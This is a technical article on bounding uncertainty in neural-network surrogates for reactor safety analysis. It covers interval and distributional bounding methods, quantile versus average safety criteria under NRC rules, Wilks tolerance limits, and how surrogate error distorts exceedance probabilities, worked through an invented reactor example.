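Even a perfect interval method is more pessimistic than the 95% bound. In the reactor example, a box that contains the true state with 95% probability needs only one limit per input, because errors are dangerous in only one direction (high power, high temperature, low pressure, low flow). If the errors are independent, all four limits hold together 95% of the time when each holds 98.7% of the time, because 0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95. For a normal distribution, that puts each limit 2.23 standard errors from the reading.

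At the worst corner of the box, all four errors reach their limits at once:

1.40 − 2.23 × (0.025 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.030) ≈ 1.21

The box bound of 1.21 is far below the limit of 1.30, so the plant would have to cut power. Two-sided limits on each input would lower the bound further, to about 1.19. But the probability that DNBR is really below 1.21 is about one in 80,000. The box bound is valid, but it holds with 99.999% probability although it is labeled as a 95% bound.

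The gap arises because errors add directly at a corner of the box, while independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares. With n inputs of equal importance, the direct sum is larger by a factor of √n, which is 2 for four inputs and 3.3 for eleven. A box around the eleven inputs of Framatome's network would also contain many points that no set of sensor errors could produce, because several inputs share a sensor. The box should instead cover the sensor errors, and the calculation should include the plant's formulas for turning sensor readings into network inputs.

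Hashemi and colleagues use an *ellipsoid*, the multidimensional version of an ellipse, which helps by leaving out states where every error is extreme at once. Their network predicts the next sensor reading from recent ones, and an alarm sounds if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. Each past reading gets an ellipsoid that contains the noise-free value with a chosen probability. An optimisation over matrices then finds an ellipsoid that is certain to contain the network's output if the inputs lie within their own ellipsoids. If the network uses four readings and each ellipsoid contains its noise-free value 99% of the time, false alarms occur at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of the time, with the fifth factor accounting for the new reading. This assumes that noise is independent from one reading to the next and that the network's own prediction error is negligible.

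For the reactor example, a 95% ellipsoid in four dimensions extends 3.08 standard errors in every direction, so its worst point has a DNBR of 1.40 − 3.08 × 0.045 ≈ 1.26. This is better than 1.21 but well short of 1.326, because the ellipsoid covers extreme errors in every direction, including those that don't lower the DNBR. The only 95% region that gives 1.326 is the set of all states with a DNBR above 1.326, and finding that set requires already knowing the output distribution.

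### How interval methods did in a 2026 comparison

Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared six fast interval methods, with an optimisation search as the baseline on the simplest problem. They trained the networks on intervals, pairing each range of inputs with the range of outputs it produces, rather than only applying IBP and CROWN to finished networks. One alternative to IBP and CROWN was a "naive" network, an ordinary network with extra inputs and outputs for the upper and lower limits. Another used intervals for the weights. Midpoint versions of IBP and CROWN learned only the centre of each output interval and left the width to the bounding method, so they come closest to bounding an ordinary surrogate after training.

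The simplest of the three test problems was a wavy curve with one input, and its networks had three layers of 16 units. The other two were physics equations, one on a line of 100 points and one for flow through porous material on a 51 × 51 grid. The networks for the line problem combined two parts, each with four layers of 64 units.

On the curve, the optimisation search took about 217 seconds. The slowest direct method took about 0.2 seconds, while CROWN took 0.02 and IBP 0.001. The direct methods are hard to compare with one another because their software differs. Accuracy varied much more from one problem to the next. The table gives results for the line problem with 500 training intervals. Coverage is the average share of the true interval that the predicted interval overlaps, and width is relative to the true width, so a perfect method would score 1 on both.

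| Method | Coverage, trained on true intervals | Width | Coverage, trained on single-point data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IBP | 0.69 | 2.07 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| CROWN | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Interval weights | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 107 |
| CROWN, midpoint | 0.97 | 2.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| IBP, midpoint | 1.00 | 12.5 | 0.80 | 5.19 |

The columns for single-point data matter most in practice, because a reference code produces one output per run. To make intervals, Faza and colleagues grouped similar runs and took the highest and lowest values in each group. A few runs seldom include the highest and lowest outputs possible within the input box around them, which probably explains why several methods learned intervals that were about 40% too narrow. Some training runs for IBP and for interval weights failed, and the table averages only the successful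 ones.

IBP and CROWN are certain to enclose every output of the *network* for inputs in the box, but their coverage was as low as 0.23. Faza and colleagues measured coverage against the true intervals of the physics equation, which the network approximated poorly. The guarantee does not cover this surrogate error, which needs its own allowance. The averages also don't show which end of the interval the methods missed. Only the lower end matters for DNBR, and an interval that covers 90% of the true range may leave out the 10% at that end.

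The best method changed with the problem. For the porous flow, with single-point data and 750 training intervals, midpoint IBP ranked first, with a coverage of 0.95 and a width of 1.64. Faza and colleagues could not fully explain why. A developer would therefore have to test several interval methods on the reactor data instead of choosing one from published rankings.

### Guaranteed limits on the whole distribution

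Newer methods try to combine the guaranteed bounds of interval methods with realistic input probabilities. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) bound the *cumulative distribution* F(y), the probability that the output is at most y. For DNBR, F(1.30) is the exceedance probability, and the 95% bound is the value of y at which F(y) reaches 5%.

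The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into many flat-sided regions and is exactly linear inside each one. To find F(y), a program takes the part of each region where the output is at most y, computes the probability that the inputs fall there, and adds up the results. The sum is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial. The method approximates other densities from above and below, and it encloses networks with smooth S-shaped units between two ReLU networks, one always above the original and one always below. In both cases, the result is two curves that are guaranteed to enclose the true F(y), and more computation brings them closer together.

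The guarantee holds only if the analyst knows the input density and every input stays within fixed limits. A normal distribution has no limits, so the analyst has to cut off its tails and account for the small probability they contain.

The number of regions can be a bigger obstacle. It can grow as the width of the widest layer raised to the power (inputs × layers). For two layers of ten units, this is 10⁸ with four uncertain inputs and 10²² with eleven. These are worst-case growth rates, and real networks may have far fewer regions, but the tests were still small. The largest network described had layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and no test had more than three random inputs.

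The average gap between the two curves ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076, depending on the dataset and the number of random inputs. In the running example, a cautious analyst would read the 95% bound from the upper curve. If that curve were 0.013 too high, the average gap for the network with 32, 16 and 8 units, it would reach 5% where the true probability is 3.7%. The bound would drop from 1.326 to 1.320, a small loss in exchange for a proven bound. With a gap of 0.076, the upper curve could already exceed 5% where the true probability is almost zero, and the calculation might give no useful 95% bound.

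Kofnov and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo with 100 million samples, and many of the estimates fell outside the guaranteed curves. In one group of tests, this happened at an average of 1,324 of 8,000 points. The curves in that group were only 0.00008 apart on average, and the standard error of a probability from 100 million draws is at most 0.00005, so a small random error can put an estimate outside them. An error of that size would not change any decision about a 5% quantile.

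*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) instead measures error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far one must move probability on average to turn one distribution into another. The method divides the inputs into regions and replaces each region with a single point that has the region's whole probability. The network runs only on those points, perhaps a hundred. Moving the probability to the points introduces error, and its effect on the output depends on how steep the network's function is. The method therefore computes a limit on the steepness around each point and combines these limits into a guaranteed upper limit on the distance between the true output distribution and the approximate one.

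The function may have jumps, but its slope between them must be bounded. In return, the method accounts for errors in the error model more directly than any other method here. The analyst sets a limit θ on the distance between the true and assumed input distributions, and the guarantee covers every distribution within that limit. For a network that behaves linearly, this adds at most the steepness times θ. In the reactor example, the steepness is 0.045 if distances are in standard errors, so an error model that is off by 0.2 would shift the output distribution by at most 0.009.

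Figueiredo and colleagues ran even smaller neural tests than Kofnov and colleagues, using single layers with ten and three inputs and weights chosen so that the inputs never mixed. They fed the three-input layer's output back in as the next input, with fresh noise each time. The guaranteed upper bound on the distance was 0.12 after one step and 0.16 after fifty, whereas the actual distance, estimated by sampling, was about 0.01.

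A bound on the Wasserstein distance also gives only a loose bound on a quantile. Suppose that an approximate DNBR distribution is normal with a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.045, and is certain to be within a distance of 0.01 of the true one. In the version of the distance that Figueiredo and colleagues use in their experiments, which is based on squared movements, 3% of the probability could still lie up to 0.058 lower than in the approximation. For a safe 95% bound, the analyst would take the 2% quantile of the approximation, 1.308, and subtract 0.058, which gives 1.25 and fails the limit. The same distance guarantees the mean to within 0.01, so the method is much better suited to bounding averages.

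### When plain sampling is enough

Sampling is usually the best way to get a 95% bound on a small network. It works with any form of network, handles any error model that a computer can draw from, and gives a standard error that anyone can check by running it again. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) object in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* that its guarantees are only statistical and rely on conditions such as few dimensions or bounded outputs. However, they study networks with random weights, and the conditions concern how closely a sample matches an entire distribution, while estimating one exceedance probability requires only independent draws.

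Sampling may miss a small pocket of states in which the network's answer is badly wrong. If the pocket has a probability of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 draws misses it 37% of the time. Such a pocket can change the exceedance probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, so missing it has little effect on a probabilistic bound. But missing it could invalidate a claim that DNBR *never* falls below the limit for any state in a given range. That claim requires IBP, CROWN or another guaranteed method, and in practice so do claims about probabilities too small to sample.

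Computing time may determine the choice of method in a plant. At about a millisecond each, 10,000 runs of Framatome's network in sequence would take ten seconds, too long for a protection system. Linearisation would take a few milliseconds. Engineers could instead sample thousands of core states beforehand on a large computer, compare each result with the linearised bound, and record the largest shortfall. The plant's processor would then compute only the linearised bound and subtract that shortfall as an allowance. In the example with two competing places along the fuel, the shortfall would be 1.384 − 1.328 = 0.056, more than half of the displayed margin. A fixed allowance would waste power in the less sensitive states, so the engineers would have reason to set separate allowances for different operating regions.

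## Should the safety statement be a quantile or an average?

For the invented reactor, sampling the sensor errors and running the network gave 10,000 possible DNBR values, with an average of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.045. An analyst has to reduce these values to one statement to compare them with the limit of 1.30, and the available statements don't all lead to the same decision.

### Ways to summarise one distribution

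The reactor's exceedance probability is 1.3%. Its quantile bound is 1.326 at the 95% level, which passes, and 1.295 at the 99% level, which fails. The 95% bound lies above the limit exactly when the exceedance probability is below 5%, so the two statements always lead to the same decision. The bound has the advantage of also showing the remaining margin in units of DNBR (0.026 at the 95% level).

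A *tail average* is the average of the worst few percent of the values. For the worst 5%, the analyst averages the lowest 500 of the 10,000 values and gets 1.307. A tail average is always at least as cautious as the quantile bound at the same level. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 5% equals the 98% bound.

The average, 1.40, is not cautious, because half of the possible states have a lower DNBR. It also hardly depends on the size of the sensor errors. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.045, the average would still be 1.40, but the exceedance probability would be 31%.

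The other statements also leave things out. Suppose that in the worst 2% of states another part of the core becomes the weakest point and DNBR drops to 1.00 there, while the rest of the distribution stays the same.

| Statement | Original distribution | Worst 2% of states at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.40 | 1.394 |
| Exceedance probability | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 95% bound | 1.326 | 1.326 |
| 99% bound | 1.295 | 1.00 |
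| Average of the worst 5% | 1.307 | 1.19 |

The 95% bound doesn't change, because it depends only on where the 5% point lies, not on how low the values beyond it go. The exceedance probability rises a little but stays well below 5%, since a state at 1.00 counts the same as a state at 1.29. The tail average drops from a pass to a clear failure.

This makes the tail average attractive wherever a small change in conditions can cause a large loss of cooling. However, the 95% bound requires only an accurate 5% point, while the tail average also depends on the far tail of the sensor error model, where calibration records are sparsest. It also depends on the network's output in unusual states, which are the most likely to lie outside the training data.

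### From one ratio to a count of rods

An average makes more sense when the averaged quantity measures harm. The analyst can estimate each rod's probability of DNB and add these probabilities to get the expected number of rods in DNB, instead of averaging DNBR.

Averaging the risk of DNB over the sensor errors requires the scatter of the heat flux formula, which the limit of 1.30 already contains. If the calculated ratio at the onset of DNB is normally distributed around 1 and 1.30 is its 95% quantile, its standard deviation is 0.30/1.645, or about 0.18. The risk of DNB is then 5% for a rod with a calculated DNBR of 1.30, 1.4% at 1.40, and 50% at 1.00. Averaged over the sensor errors, the risk for the invented reactor's hottest rod is 1.7%. This is higher than the 1.4% at the displayed value of 1.40 because the states with lower DNBR add more risk than the states with higher DNBR remove.

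If Pᵢ is the risk of rod i, the expected number of rods in DNB is

E[N] = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The formula holds even if the rods' errors are correlated.

The NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a chapter of the agency's manual for reviewers, accepts either a quantile or a count of rods. It gives two rules for normal operation and for the disturbances that a plant should expect to meet:

- *The hot-rod rule.* With 95% probability at 95% confidence, the hottest rod in the core does not go through DNB or boiling transition.
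- *The 99.9% rule.* At least 99.9% of the rods in the core do not go through DNB or boiling transition.

In either case, the analyst must consider instrument errors and identify the source of each uncertainty. In the *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of a statistical method from the reactor developer NuScale Power, NRC staff associate the hot-rod rule with pressurised-water reactors and the 99.9% rule with boiling-water reactors.

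In a boiling-water reactor, some of the water boils as it rises through the core, and a thin film of liquid climbs each rod while a stream of steam and droplets flows past. If the film dries out, the rod overheats, which engineers call boiling transition. The safety quantity is the *critical power ratio* (CPR), the power at which a fuel bundle would reach boiling transition divided by its actual power. The patent *Determination of operating limit minimum critical power ratio* sets out how analysts find the lowest acceptable CPR under the 99.9% rule:

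1. Choose a state of the core, such as its power, flow and pressure.
2. Calculate the CPR of each bundle, and then of each rod from its position and power.
3. Use the scatter of the CPR formula in laboratory tests to find each rod's probability of boiling transition, and add up the probabilities.
4. Repeat with many random draws of the measurement and modelling errors, which gives a distribution for the expected number of rods.
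5. Compare the result with 0.1% of the rods. If it differs, change the starting state and repeat until the two agree.

The lowest CPR in the core at that point becomes the limit.

### Where the two rules disagree

The core in the patent has about 500 bundles of about 100 rods each, or about 50,000 rods, so the 99.9% rule allows an expected 50 rods in boiling transition. Suppose that 40 rods each have a 50% risk and the others have almost none. The expected number is then 20 rods, or 0.04%, so the core passes the 99.9% rule. But it fails the hot-rod rule, which allows the hottest rod a risk of only 5%.

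A core can also pass the hot-rod rule but fail the 99.9% rule. If 5,000 rods each have a 2% risk, the expected number affected is 100, or 0.2% of the rods in the core, which is twice what the 99.9% rule allows. But no rod has a risk above 2%, so the core passes the hot-rod rule.

If the rods in a group each have a 5% risk, the 99.9% rule allows at most 50/0.05 = 1,000 of them. The hot-rod rule is therefore stricter in a core with fewer than 1,000 rods near the limit, and the 99.9% rule is stricter in a core with more.

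Neither rule depends on whether the rods would fail together. If the 40 rods at 50% risk are independent, the number in boiling transition will usually be between 14 and 26. If one shared error determines the outcome for all of them, the number is either 0 or 40. The expected number is 20 in both cases. People sometimes restate the hot-rod rule as a 95% probability that *no* rod loses cooling, which is fair if one rod is much closer to the limit than the others, or if the rods share most of their error. With 5,000 independent rods at 2% risk, however, at least one would almost certainly lose cooling.

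Boiling-water reactors in the United States can now use both rules at once. In *Transmittal of TSTF-564, "Safety Limit MCPR"*, the Technical Specifications Task Force (2017), which represents reactor owners, asked the NRC to let these plants base their safety limit on 95/95 instead of 99.9%. It wanted the change because the 99.9% limit depends on how power is distributed over the core, which changes with each load of fuel, so plants often needed a licence amendment at short notice. The 95/95 limit depends only on the type of fuel. The task force called both approaches statistically valid.

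The NRC staff accepted the change in the *Final Model Safety Evaluation*, a November 2018 template for approving such requests. Plants still calculate the 99.9% value and base their day-to-day operating limit on it. The staff expected this value always to be higher than the 95/95 value because it covers uncertainties specific to the plant and the fuel load, which the 95/95 value leaves out, and because 99.9% is more conservative than 95%.

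The comparison of percentages is weak, because 99.9% is a share of rods and 95% is a probability for one rod. In the core with 40 rods at 50% risk, the 99.9% rule is more lenient. But the new arrangement excludes such a core, because the 99.9% value can no longer be lower than the 95/95 value. A rod with a 50% risk has a CPR of about 1.00, and the minimums that the task force proposed for five fuel types run from 1.05 to 1.07.

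A neural network can support either rule, but the two rules need different outputs. A network that returns only the lowest DNBR, like Framatome's, suits the hot-rod rule. A rule that counts rods needs the DNBR of every rod, or at least the number of rods at each level of DNBR.

### Averaging over noise and averaging over ignorance

Suppose the display stays at 1.40 for a whole day. If the sensor errors are pure noise that changes from moment to moment, DNBR will be below 1.30 for about 1.3% of the day, or 19 minutes. If the errors are constant biases, there is a 1.3% probability that DNBR is below 1.30 all day, and otherwise it is never below 1.30. In both cases, the exceedance probability is 1.3% and the expected time below the limit is about 19 minutes.

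Statisticians call variation from case to case *aleatory*, and uncertainty about a fixed but unknown fact *epistemic*. An unknown bias in a flow meter is epistemic. So is an error in the heat flux formula, which is the same in every reactor that uses the formula.

An analyst can keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty apart by running the sampling in two loops. The outer loop draws a value for each unknown bias. For each set of biases, the inner loop draws many noise values and calculates an exceedance probability. The result is a distribution of exceedance probabilities.

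In the running example, suppose bias and noise each contribute half of the output variance, so each has a standard deviation of 0.032 in DNBR. If the bias is zero, the exceedance probability is 0.08%. If the bias lowers the true DNBR by 0.052, its 95% worst case, the exceedance probability is 6.7%. The mean exceedance probability over all biases is again 1.3%. With a 5% limit on the exceedance probability, the reactor passes if the limit applies to the mean but fails if it applies to the 95% quantile.

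The argument for the mean is that it is the correct probability that DNBR is below 1.30 right now, given everything the analyst knows. It also accounts for unfavourable biases, which are few but make it sixteen times larger than the value for zero bias. The argument for the quantile is that the bias persists. An operator who relies on the mean accepts a 6.7% probability that this particular plant will spend more than 5% of its time below the limit for as long as the bias lasts. The quantile is better suited to errors that persist or that many plants share, and the mean to errors that come and go.

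The 99.9% rule uses the mean. In the General Electric patent *Method and system for direct evaluation of operating limit minimum critical power*, Shaug, Heck and colleagues calculate the expected number of rods in boiling transition for one set of plant conditions and model parameters. They then vary the conditions and parameters together and take the mean or median of the resulting histogram. They describe the regulatory requirement as no more than 0.1% of rods in boiling transition, shown with 50% confidence.

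A mean can hide a small chance of a large violation. Suppose the CPR formula has a 90% probability of being sound for a new fuel design, which would put 10 rods at risk, and a 10% probability of being too optimistic, which would put 200 at risk. The mean is 29 rods, or 0.06% of the core, which meets the requirement. But there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.4%, four times the allowed share. Requiring more confidence in the mean would not help, because its confidence interval shrinks towards the mean as the analyst runs more trials. Only a high quantile of the histogram would show the 200 rods.

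Shaug and colleagues also found that the usual method was considerably more cautious than it appeared. Analysts calculated the safety limit for the flattest possible power distribution, which puts the most rods close to boiling transition, but they calculated the effect of a disturbance for a sharply peaked distribution, which makes the worst bundle lose the most margin. This combination is cautious because no core has both distributions at once. That caution may have compensated for the leniency of using the mean, so a plant that adopts a more realistic calculation should recheck whether the mean is still adequate.

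Some analysts deliberately combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Adamsson and Le Corre (2011), in *On a Best-Estimate Approach to the Calculation of Dryout Probability*, write the true margin as the calculated margin plus a single error term that covers both the model's defects and random effects. The probability of dryout is then the share of all possible tests with the same calculated margin in which the rod would dry out. In tests with changing conditions, the instruments show only whether a rod dried out, not by how much, so Adamsson and Le Corre fit an S-shaped curve of dryout probability against calculated margin. The curve gives the risk per rod needed for a count of rods. But that risk is an average over the tests, and it assumes the error has no detectable pattern. If the model is consistently optimistic in one kind of condition, the average will understate the risk there.

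An average over equipment states can be high even when one state is much less safe. In *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) simulated a small pipe break in a pressurised-water reactor with different combinations of working safety pumps, and checked whether the fuel's metal wall stayed below 600 °C. The probability that it did was 0.9998 over all combinations, but 0.8333 in the worst combination they included, with only the two low-pressure pump trains working. That combination barely lowers the average because its probability is only 0.12%. An analyst deciding how often to maintain the high-pressure pumps can use the average, but an operator who knows that those pumps have just failed needs the lower figure.

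The figure of 0.8333 is rough. The outer loop for that combination had only six states, and 0.8333 is 5/6, so one of the six probably failed.

Yu and colleagues also report an average margin, calculated only over the cases that satisfy the limit. If a case with a small margin gets slightly worse and crosses the limit, it drops out of the average, and the average goes up. The average is therefore informative only alongside the probability of satisfying the limit, which is how they present it.

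### How many runs does a 95/95 statement need?

A *tolerance limit* applies the 95/95 requirement to a finite number of runs. It is calculated so that, if many analysts repeated the whole procedure with fresh draws, at least 95% of them would get a value no higher than the true 95% bound.

The most common recipe comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each run has a 95% probability of giving a DNBR above the true 95% bound. The probability that all n runs do so is 0.95ⁿ, if the runs are independent. In every other case, the lowest of the n values is at or below the true bound and is therefore a safe statement. The analyst needs

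1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which first holds at n = 59. As with other random sampling, the number of uncertain inputs makes no difference.

The analyst can also use the second-lowest value. It is safe if at least two runs fall below the true bound, so the calculation has to exclude the cases with none and with exactly one:

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.95

This takes 93 runs. Using the third-lowest value takes 124.

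These small numbers made the method popular with users of slow codes. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, full Monte Carlo took too many runs to be practical for complex accident codes. Response surfaces, which are simple surrogates fitted to the code's results, needed more simulations as the number of inputs grew. Surrogates were used for this purpose before the current interest in neural networks. Anderson and Basehore (1987) compared two Monte Carlo analyses of a DNBR limit. One used a response surface, the usual tool until then, and the other used a fast physics code that divided the water into only six channels.

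In *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analysis of Departure from Nucleate Boiling Limiting Case*, Brown, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied the recipe to DNBR. They studied a break in a main steam pipe, which overcools the reactor and makes its power rise again, and assumed that the most effective control rod assembly was stuck outside the core. They ran 59 simulations of the full core with the pumps working and 59 with the pumps stopped. The core kept some margin to the DNBR limit in both cases, but came closer to it with the pumps working.

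Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, tested whether Wilks' method bounds the 95% quantile as often as the theory predicts. They used the NRC's TRACE code to simulate a test in which water sprays cooled a full-size mock fuel bundle. They ran the code 1,000 times with random values for 31 uncertain inputs and took the 95% quantile of the peak temperatures as the true value. Then they drew 1,000 random subsets of 59 runs and found that the hottest run was above the true quantile in 949 of them. The count was 955 for the second-hottest of 93 runs and 956 for the third-hottest of 124. The theory predicts 950 or slightly more each time, and the results agree with it to within the normal random variation of about 7 either way.

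They also saw that larger samples gave values closer to the true quantile, but thought this would bring no benefit in licensing, since the most extreme value is enough to show that a limit holds. That is right when there is plenty of margin, but when there is little, the extreme value can violate the limit even though the true quantile meets it.

On average, a share k/(n + 1) of the distribution lies below the k-th lowest of n values. For the lowest of 59, that share is 1/60, or 1.7%, so an analyst who wants a 95% bound gets a 98.3% bound on average. For the invented reactor, the average result would be a DNBR of 1.296, which is below the limit, although the true 95% bound is 1.326. The result would also vary widely, falling between 1.26 and 1.33 in nine out of ten repetitions.

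| Runs | Value used | Average position | Probability that the invented reactor fails the 1.30 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Lowest | 98.3% | 54% |
| 93 | 2nd lowest | 97.9% | 35% |
| 124 | 3rd lowest | 97.6% | 22% |
| 2,326 | 100th lowest | 95.7% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 464th lowest | 95.4% | Almost zero |

With 59 runs, the reactor would be more likely to fail than to pass, even though it meets the 95% criterion. A 2008 bootstrap study of neural networks used 2,326 runs. The 100th lowest of 2,326 gives 94.8% confidence, and reaching 95% would require the 99th lowest, which is almost the same value. A network that takes a millisecond per run finishes 2,326 runs in a little over two seconds, so a fast surrogate removes the excess caution that comes from having few runs.

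An analyst with only 59 runs could also recover some of the margin by assuming that the outputs are normally distributed. The tolerance limit is then the average minus about 2.02 standard deviations, which is about 1.31 for the invented reactor, just above its limit. Brown and colleagues calculated both a limit from a fitted distribution and the Wilks value. The recovered margin depends on the assumed distribution being accurate in the tail, which 59 runs can hardly confirm.

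Fast surrogate runs don't help with every finite sample, because each additional data point for a heat flux formula requires an experiment. The Technical Specifications Task Force calculates its limits as μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the ratio between measured and predicted critical power. The multiplier κ is 1.76 for 500 test points and 1.70 for 2,000, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of points grows. For 1,000 points, no bias and a standard deviation of 3.5%, the limit is 1 + 1.727 × 0.035 = 1.06.

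The task force also suggested a standard κ of 1.8 for old fuel types when the manufacturer had not supplied the number of test points. The NRC staff disagreed because a κ of 1.8 corresponds to 300 points, and a particular formula might be based on fewer. A plant would therefore have to justify its κ.

The confidence level in a 95/95 statement accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes in the sensor error model or the network. A bound from 59 runs of the code itself contains no surrogate error, and its unintended conservatism may have covered some mistakes in the error model. Analysts who replace those runs with thousands of network runs lose both protections and have to add explicit allowances for both kinds of error.

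### Keeping the whole distribution

An analyst who stores the outputs doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance. The 10,000 values from the invented reactor can be used to estimate the probability that DNBR is below 1.30, 1.28 or any other value, unless only a few samples fall below that value.

Lamba Karanam (2026), in *A Probabilistic Optical-Layer Surrogate for Risk-Aware Control-Plane Decision Making*, built this flexibility into the surrogate itself. The system is a fibre-optic network, where a controller chooses a route for each light signal and needs to know whether the signal will be readable when it arrives. The safety margin is the signal quality minus the minimum needed for reliable reception. A physics simulator takes about 2.6 seconds to evaluate one route, and the surrogate takes about 0.005 milliseconds.

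The surrogate is a *mixture density network*. It returns the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves, which together describe a complete distribution of the margin. The controller can use this distribution to calculate the probability that the margin falls below any threshold. The usual alternative, *quantile regression*, trains a network to return particular quantiles, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. If the controller later needs a different quantile, somebody has to retrain the network or interpolate between the quantiles it already returns.

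In one experiment, Lamba Karanam simulated 200 light paths whose amplifiers slowly got worse. One controller rerouted a signal when the surrogate's single best estimate of the margin fell below zero, and another did so when the probability of a negative margin exceeded a chosen risk budget.

| Controller | Signals that failed before rerouting | Unnecessary reroutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate below zero | 79 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
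| Risk budget of 30% | 3 of 200 | 94 of 200 |
| Risk budget of 20% | 0 of 200 | 142 of 200 |

The best-estimate controller reacted too late, as expected, because it compares the plain average with the limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Lamba Karanam acknowledges, because a best-estimate controller with a fixed safety allowance would have rerouted earlier. The experiment shows how strongly the outcome depends on the risk budget, which an operator could change here without retraining anything, but it doesn't show that a distribution works better than a well-chosen allowance.

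The surrogate's probabilities also transferred to a new simulator less well than its ranking of routes. Lamba Karanam trained a reduced version of the surrogate on one simulator and tested it on another. Its 80% intervals contained 84% of the results on the original simulator and 25% on the new one. A controller could still use the surrogate to pick the better of two routes with some success, but not to decide whether a route met a 20% risk budget.

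Being able to query any threshold also lets people choose a reactor's safety statement after seeing the results. The invented reactor passes with the 95% bound and the average of the worst 5%, but fails with the 99% bound. Anyone who sees all three before choosing will be tempted to pick one that keeps the plant running, so the engineers and the regulator have to agree on the statement and its probability level before the plant produces a reading.

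## Can an accurate network give a wrong probability?

The invented reactor's exceedance probability of 1.3% is the share of possible true states for which the network predicts a DNBR below 1.30. The reference code might put a different share below that limit. Suppose the network's DNBR is 0.02 too high wherever it predicts less than 1.33, and exactly right everywhere else. The error affects only 6% of the states, so the average error is 0.0012, less than 0.1% of the DNBR. But the code would also put the states that the network places between 1.30 and 1.32 below the limit, so the true exceedance probability would be 3.8%, nearly three times the network's figure.

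An exceedance probability depends only on which side of the limit each state falls. An error of 0.02 doesn't change the classification of a state at 1.45, but it can cause a safe state at 1.31 to be classified as unsafe. An average error weights all states equally, and most of them are far from the limit, so it can be small even when the probability is wrong.

### Li and Xiu's counterexamples

Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, argued that using only samples from a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability, no matter how accurate the surrogate is. They described a system by a function g that is negative when the system fails. For the reactor, g would be DNBR minus 1.30.

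In their first counterexample, g is 0 in every state, so the system never fails. The surrogate returns −1/N in every state, so its error is 1/N, which can be made as small as desired by increasing N. But −1/N is always negative, so the surrogate's failure probability is 100% for every N. If the surrogate is instead a tiny sine wave around zero, its failure probability is about 50%.

The second counterexample uses a more ordinary surrogate. A single input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and g is −1 when the input is negative and 0 when it is positive, so the true failure probability is 50%. Li and Xiu fitted g with polynomials of higher and higher degree, which reduces the average squared error towards zero. But a polynomial cannot reproduce a jump exactly, so it oscillates around zero for positive inputs. It is negative for about half of them, which keeps the surrogate's failure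 probability near 75%.

Both counterexamples need g to be exactly zero in a large share of states. This can happen with water boiling at a fixed pressure, which stays at one temperature, if the limit is set at exactly that temperature. But DNBR varies smoothly with the state of the core, and sensor errors spread it over a continuous range, so the probability that it is exactly 1.30 is zero. The network's exceedance probability therefore approaches the code's as the network's error shrinks. Li and Xiu's "however accurate" is too strong for DNBR, and the practical question is how accurate the network has to be.

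Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, proved a more reassuring result for errors that come from solving physics equations approximately. If the failing states form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the error in the failure probability behaves like the model's error multiplied by a standard estimate of that probability. The error in the failure probability therefore shrinks along with the probability.

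The multiplier can still be large. In the reactor example, a consistent error of 0.001 near the limit changes the 1.3% probability by about 0.075 percentage points, or 6% of its value. To get the probability within 10% of its value, the network's error near the limit would have to be below 0.002. The multiplier is larger for rarer events because the output distribution falls off more steeply further from its centre.

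### How far off can the probability be?

If the network and the code never differ by more than e in any state, there is a firm answer. Let L be the limit. Whenever the code's value is below L, the network's value is below L + e. Whenever the network's value is below L − e, the code's value is below L. The true exceedance probability therefore lies between two probabilities that an analyst can read from the network's outputs:

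P(N < L − e) ≤ P(C < L) ≤ P(N < L + e)

The analyst simply counts the stored outputs again, with the limit shifted down by e and then up by e. For the invented reactor, the results are:

| Largest error e | Lowest possible exceedance probability | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.005 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.04 | 0.1% | 9% |

If the network's error e is 0.04, which is only 3% of the DNBR, the exceedance probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9%, so it is impossible to tell whether the reactor meets a 5% criterion. The reactor certainly meets that criterion if e is 0.01.

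By the same reasoning, the network's error moves the 95% bound by at most e, so the code's 95% bound is between 1.286 and 1.366 if e is 0.04. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) uses a uniform error bound in the same way to correct a quantile margin calculated from a surrogate. The decision about the reactor is no easier, since the range for the bound also includes 1.30, but an engineer can compare a DNBR error of 0.04 directly with the remaining margin of 0.026, which isn't possible with a probability of 1.3%.

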